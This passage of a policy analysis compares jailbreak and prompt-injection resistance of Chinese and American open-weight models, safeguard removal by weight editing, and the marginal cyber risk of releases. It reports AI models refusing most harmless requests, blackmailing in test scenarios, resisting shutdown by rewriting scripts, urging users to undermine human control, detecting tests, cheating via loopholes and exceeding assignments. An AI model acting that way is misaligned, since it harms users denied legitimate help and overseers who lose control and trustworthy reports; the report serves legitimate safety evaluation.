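On single prompts, the Chinese and American averages are almost the same, at 12.7% and 11.2%. In conversations, the Chinese models average 71.4% and the American ones 51.7%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. However, the American models differ by up to 61 points and the Chinese ones by up to 38, so a model's developer is a much better guide to its result than its country.

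The American average also depends a lot on Gemma 3 1B, which has only about a billion parameters. It would be a poor replacement for any of the larger models, and it may be too weak to follow a long attack. Without it, the average rises to 60.3% and the gap shrinks to 11 points.

Of the 12 possible switches from these American models to the Chinese ones, eight would give the user a model that is easier to attack in conversation, and four a harder one. Three of those four start from Llama. Llama was the most downloaded American family and Qwen is the most popular Chinese one, so Llama to Qwen is probably the most common switch. In Cisco's test, it barely changes the attack success rate (87.0% for Llama, 86.2% for Qwen). Switching from gpt-oss-20b to Qwen3-32B would more than double the rate.

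Users who chose a European model over a Chinese one would not have gotten a safer model either, since Mistral Large 2 had the worst score in both parts of the test.

Cisco attributes the differences to the developers' priorities. It says Google and OpenAI put more work into safety, while Meta expects the companies that deploy Llama to add their own protections. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all discussed reducing the risk of malicious fine-tuning in their technical documents. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not discuss safety or security in theirs, according to Cisco. This explanation is plausible, but Cisco inferred it from the documents after seeing the scores and did not test it.

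The researchers warn that their automated scoring may contain errors and that repeating the test might give different results. They report holding 499 conversations across all models. If that is the total for all eight, each model had only about 62, and a ten-point difference between two models could be chance.

Cisco ran the tests with part of AI Defense, a product it sells for protecting AI systems, and its paper recommends buying this kind of protection. The company therefore gains if all open models look unsafe, but it has no obvious reason to make Chinese models look worse than American ones.

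### Open models against closed ones

Cisco later tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), attacks in conversation succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model, a wider range than for the open models. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, so at least one closed American model did far worse on these than any of the eight open ones. The best closed model was much safer than any of the open models, but switching from a Chinese open model to a closed American one will not necessarily give a user a safer model.

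*aiXamine*, a set of automated tests for safety, security and privacy, ranks open and closed models together. It scores how well each model resists three kinds of jailbreak, and 100 is the best possible score. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | China | Open | 99.5 |
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | United States | Closed | 98.5 |
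| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | United States | Open | 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | United States | Closed | 90.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | United States | Open | 87.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | United States | Closed | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | United States | Closed | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | Open | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | United States | Closed | 51.4 |

*aiXamine* (2026) lists OpenAI's two open models as GPT-120B and GPT-20B, evidently the gpt-oss models. Their scores for jailbreak resistance are close to GPT-5's, which suggests that a developer can build good resistance into open weights. A Chinese open model scored highest. On this test, a firm that switched from gpt-oss-120b to Qwen3.5 would have gained some resistance to jailbreaks.

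That result contradicts the claim that users who switched would get a less safe model, at least for this pair of models and this risk. But it is only one test, and its three kinds of attack come from published research. Alibaba could have trained Qwen3.5 to resist them, and the model might do worse against an attack that a skilled person designed specifically for it. CAISI found that kind of difference when it tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking.

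### Differences between versions and over time

Alibaba's models seem to have become much more resistant to attacks between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which came out about ten months later. Cisco's attacks succeeded in 86% of conversations with Qwen3, but Qwen3.5 was tested with different attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, both older models, had almost the same low score in *aiXamine*. But Gemini 3 did worse than either gpt-oss model despite being newer, so age explains only part of the differences between models.

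Two versions of a model from the same developer can also differ sharply. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek's V3.2 and a variant called V3.2-Speciale. Jailbreak attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time against V3.2, 30.5% against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 45.3% against Speciale. Without a jailbreak, Speciale gave harmful answers to 11.7% of requests, compared with 0.3% for V3.2. A Llama user who switched to DeepSeek could have ended up with a safer model or a less safe one, depending on which version they chose.

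In Anthropic's tests, the later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two simple ways around the safeguards worked 64% and 92% of the time. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that when Anthropic altered the weights to remove the safeguards, the refusal rate fell to 6% and the model kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous. Safeguards on American open-weight models can also be removed by altering the weights.

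Chinese developers were becoming more cautious by late 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing them. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. In December, DeepSeek published a policy of approving weight releases separately from online launches, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If this continues, users who turn to Chinese models in 2027 may find them harder to misuse than the ones CAISI tested, and fewer of the best ones may be available to download.

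Buyers would struggle to check any of this from the developers' own documents. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results at or before launch (The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). The companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so we can't tell from this count which country's developers disclose more.

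### How the host, the filter and the grader change a score

The same model can get very different scores on different servers. In August 2026, Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research, which audits AI models, tested Kimi K3 in two set-ups. One used Moonshot's own service, with its filter running and the model's reasoning mode on, so the model worked through a problem before answering. The other used the published weights on the American host Together AI's servers, with no filter and reasoning off. The table shows results from *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal 2026).

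| What the test measured | Moonshot's service | Together AI's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Honesty when the prompt rewards lying (best score 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

K3 looks much safer on Moonshot's service, but also much less useful, because it refused most of the harmless requests. Agarwal attributes these refusals to Moonshot's filter, not to the model. An American firm that rents K3 from an American host would get results closer to those in the second column.

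Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning mode together, so the audit cannot show how much each contributed. Other tests changed one thing at a time. According to ChinaTechNews, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

Reasoning may lower the safety score. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 75.6% of jailbreak attempts with reasoning off and 52.0% with it on. If reasoning affects K3 similarly, K3 scored better on Moonshot's service because of the filter and despite the reasoning. But Qwen3-8B is much smaller than K3, which may behave differently.

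Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Someone who downloads the weights benefits only from the training, as with gpt-oss or Llama. A fair comparison between a Chinese and an American open model would therefore run both without filters, or put the same filter on both.

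The choice of attack changes the ranking too. Agarwal also ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, scored from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored best, at 0.032, ahead of K3 at 0.048 and GPT-4o at 0.053. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored worst, at 0.203. Yet Struppek and colleagues had got past V4 Pro's safeguards almost every time with their own attacks.

In the blackmail scenario, V4 Pro behaved harmfully in 98% of runs, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. K3's rate was about a quarter of V4 Pro's even without the filter, so the two Chinese developers' models differed widely on this test too. In 91% of the unfiltered blackmail runs, K3 stated that it was being tested, and it might act differently in a situation it took to be real.

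Most of these tests use another AI model to grade the answers, and graders disagree. Agarwal read 100 of K3's answers by hand and judged that K3 had recognised the test in all of them. GPT-5.4 found this in 93 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73. Both graders received shortened versions of some answers, which may explain what they missed. The 20-point difference between the two graders is as large as the gap between the Chinese and American averages in Cisco's conversations, which a single, much older model graded.

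Language also affects the results, which matters for the universities and governments abroad that Just Security discusses. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested models in ten languages. The open models were safest in English, while English was one of the least safe languages for Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet. The least safe model was an American one, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Two sizes of Qwen differed widely in safety. Most of the other comparisons give each model a single score, which may understate the risk of an open model, Chinese or American, to someone who uses it in a language other than English.

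## How far weaker safeguards change the risk

How much harm weak safeguards do depends on who is using the model. A company running a customer-service agent wants a model that ignores hidden instructions and refuses abusive requests, so weaker safeguards hurt the company and its customers. A criminal wants a model that complies with harmful requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, whether the model is American or Chinese, so a criminal cares mostly about how capable the model is.

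Supporters of restrictions mostly worry about the criminal, while opponents who warn about unsafe Chinese models mostly worry about the company. A restriction could help with one problem and worsen the other, so they need separate estimates.

### What an honest user loses

For a firm that runs AI agents, the main cost of a less robust model is more successful hijackings:

> extra hijackings = attacks the agent meets × (success rate against the new model − success rate against the old one)

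Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's agent reads ten emails a month that contain hidden instructions. If attacks succeed 5% of the time against the American model and 25% of the time against its Chinese replacement, the firm goes from one hijacking every two months, on average, to five. The customers whose details the agent handles did not choose the model and usually cannot find out which one it is.

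However, the American open model may be less robust. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, published in December 2026. Within 15 attempts, hidden instructions compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American open model, was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%. Switching from it to any Chinese model in the tracker would not have made a firm more vulnerable on this test.

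Slanted answers do harm even without an attacker. A firm that uses a Chinese model to summarise the news passes on to its readers whatever bias the model has. If the firm used the model to fix software instead, it and its customers would probably never notice the bias.

An agent can also break its instructions even when nobody is attacking it. In a November 2026 test by A Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company, each agent had to investigate one suspected flaw in a practice system. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assignment at least 4.5% of the time, compared with under 2.5% for the other models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. This wouldn't bother an attacker, but a security firm hired to test one system could find that its agent had touched another.

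Gray Swan also measured how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, but two other closed American models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 50.9% and 62.8%. As in Cisco's tests, a model's developer is a better guide to its results than its country of origin.

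Honest users can partly protect themselves by adding filters and limiting what an agent may do, but small firms often won't. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, says that someone who hosts an open model wants it to have "reasonable alignment built in." The model's own safeguards matter a great deal for small firms, and the substitution claim is strongest for them.

### What a malicious user loses

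CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards using only prompts, so it calls the results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Comparing GLM-5.2's refusal rates with those of an American open model therefore reveals little about what a determined criminal could do with either.

Refusals stop some people, such as someone who impulsively asks a public chatbot for help with a crime and gives up when it declines. But such people rarely download weights, so restricting open-weight releases would not change which model they use.

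Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models that people had deliberately stripped of their safeguards. Western models, including France's Mistral, were the base for 57% of them and Chinese models for 38%. By the study's breakdown, Meta's and Google's families account for about 39% of the total, which puts American and Chinese models roughly level.

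The Chinese share of new entries rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Garcia and colleagues think the shift reflects availability. People modify Qwen because it is widely used, and the most active modifiers work with both Western and Chinese models.

If that is right, the diversion ratio among misusers is high. They have no brand loyalty and no compliance department, so they would use Chinese weights if new American ones stopped appearing. But the study covers only Hugging Face, and no human checked how the AI model sorted the entries. Some people who use modified models are security researchers and hobbyists who mean no harm.

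The Chinese share of these modified models is also lower than the 70% share of all new derivatives that Lambert and Brand found in February 2026. If people chose models based on availability alone, the two shares would probably be similar. The two studies count different things, but the gap may mean that some people who remove safeguards still prefer Western models.

### The marginal risk of a release

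A model's marginal risk is the harm its release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it, including with other open models they can download. If a criminal can get the same help from Qwen, an American release with the same abilities has a marginal risk close to zero, however dangerous it would be on its own.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers estimated how dangerous a skilled misuser could make the model in biology and hacking, and compared the result with existing open models. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model.

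Independent figures on general ability are consistent with this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, compared with 142.2 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 and 145.8 for a large Qwen3 model that Alibaba released 11 days before gpt-oss. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the models may have been about equally capable.

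A model's general ability is a poor guide to how good it is at a particular dangerous skill. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss was behind DeepSeek's V3.1 overall but ahead of it at hacking. An official deciding whether to block a model would have to compare it with the alternatives on each skill the rule is meant to control.

### When the American model is behind or level

Restricting an American model that is weaker than the best Chinese open model does almost nothing to limit misusers, who can already use the Chinese one. The same is largely true if the two models are equally capable, because having both adds little to having one.

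Misusers wouldn't save money with the American model either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. The estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running the weights on rented servers might pay more or less.

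The exception is that an American model could be much less capable than Kimi K3 and still be the best one a misuser can run on a home computer. Alibaba's many small models make that less likely, but the public capability comparisons mostly cover the largest models, so they would not show whether an American model leads among small ones.

A restriction in these cases would probably harm honest users less than opponents suggest. People who would choose an American model that is no better than Qwen may well have a reason to avoid Chinese models, and would be slow to switch.

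### When the American model is ahead

A restriction on an American model that is ahead keeps a capability from misusers until a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one. The time it buys is roughly

> months bought = months by which Chinese open models trail the frontier − months by which the blocked American model trails it

The best closed models are nearly all American. If Chinese open models are six months behind them, and the blocked American model is four months behind, the rule delays the release of equally capable open weights by two months. The delay would be the full six months only if an American company was about to publish the weights of its best model.

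Several organisations have estimated the first of these numbers. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber skills.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the longer attacks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI trusts the second comparison less because it is based on fewer tests. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

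In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later Epoch analysis, covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. NIST thought the same model trailed the leading American systems by only about four months, according to The Straits Times.

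| Who estimated | Open model | Skill | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |

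CAISI's earlier estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the highest of the recent government estimates. It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its tests. Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at three months, so the gap has widened a little by its index.

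### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train on public benchmarks, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmark results and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the post, private tests can also overstate the gap, because people who run them often rent Chinese models from outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

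Memorization can distort cyber tests as well. Help Net Security reports that when the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code memorized during training in roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. Closed models did the same, so it is hard to tell whether memorization raises the scores of open or closed models more.

A Security's test seems to show no lag. GLM-5.3 found 86% of the planted flaws per run and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The company built the practice systems for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. But the test included no Anthropic model, and the Google model was from the cheaper Flash line. The agents also started from prepared leads, which is easier than planning an attack alone.

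A lag of a few months can also mean a very large difference in ability. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and the best American models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. Yet in Anthropic's own tests in September, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times. The two tests were different, but they suggest that a capability can go from missing to available in open models within weeks.

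### How much time a restriction would have bought

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025, is the best real example of an American open model that was ahead on a dangerous skill. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, overtook it on only one of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks. So blocking gpt-oss would have kept its hacking abilities from misusers for about three months by one benchmark and longer by the other. The delay would have been shorter if a Chinese model that CAISI didn't test, such as Qwen, was already as good.

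Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and it scored 155.1 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open model released the same month by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. If Meta had tried to publish Muse Spark's weights and a rule had stopped it, the blocked model would have been 3.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Epoch equates eight points with four months, so that lead is a little under two months. Both scores are uncertain enough that the lead might not be real.

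The upper limit on the added risk comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, because it could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that people could download a model with comparable abilities. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, misusers would have had those abilities about five months sooner. The researchers work for Anthropic, which gains if open models look dangerous, but their five-month figure is within the range of the government estimates. No American company has proposed to publish a model that close to the frontier.

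It is therefore reasonable to guess that blocking one release of the kind American companies have made, or might have made, would delay misusers by two or three months. The delay would be four to seven months only if the company would otherwise have opened its best model. A permanent rule would maintain the delay for as long as American developers would otherwise have led, and would gain nothing at other times.

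### What the time is worth

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic's defenders used this time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Vulnerabilities must still be fixed after they are found, and many organisations are slow to install updates, but even a few months helps if defenders use them. A release restriction would not stop defenders from using a model, because the developer could still offer it to them as a closed service.

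None of the lag estimates covers biology separately. CAISI's biology questions tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse, not what it knew, and UK AISI says its results can't be applied to other skills. A delay may also help less in biology than in software, because a software company can fix a flaw within days, while new vaccines and better disease surveillance take much longer than the few months a restriction might add.

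The lag also depends on Chinese developers. If they withhold their best weights, by choice or because of China's draft export controls, misusers have to wait longer for a substitute for restricted American models.

A restriction also hurts honest users most when the American model is ahead, because developers who would have switched to it stay on Qwen. So the benefit and the harm tend to rise together. Policymakers would gain the most time by blocking the models that opponents of restriction most want released.

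### Each side's releases as the other's excuse

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss how much dangerous capability a series of releases makes available to anyone. An American developer can say that its model adds little to what Chinese developers have published, and a Chinese developer can then say the same about the American model. If each release were 5% more capable than the best open model before it, ten releases would raise capability by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Since weights can't be recalled, nobody could undo the increase.

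Opponents of restriction can reply that an American rule would stop only American developers. Chinese models have led the open rankings since December 2024, so the developers who have had the excuse that a stronger open model was already available are mostly American. Blocking a second-place American model would not slow the next Chinese one. There is also little sign that American restraint encourages Chinese restraint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed throughout 2025 and 2026, but Chinese developers continued to publish theirs.

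This reply works well when the American model is behind or level. It is weaker when the American model leads, because releasing it would raise the baseline and give the next developer an excuse. Chinese developers have also begun to show a little restraint. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. That delay is much shorter than the lags in the table, and Anthropic's researchers still found the safeguards easy to get past.

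Governments could avoid the problem by comparing each model with a fixed limit instead of with its latest rival. For example, a rule might ban publishing the weights of any model that can take over a defended network without human help, whatever else is already available. Such a limit would do little unless China applied it too. MacCarthy thinks a narrow, technical agreement like this is possible, and notes that American and Chinese police already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. However, both governments see those criminals as a nuisance, whereas they also want advanced cyber capabilities for themselves.
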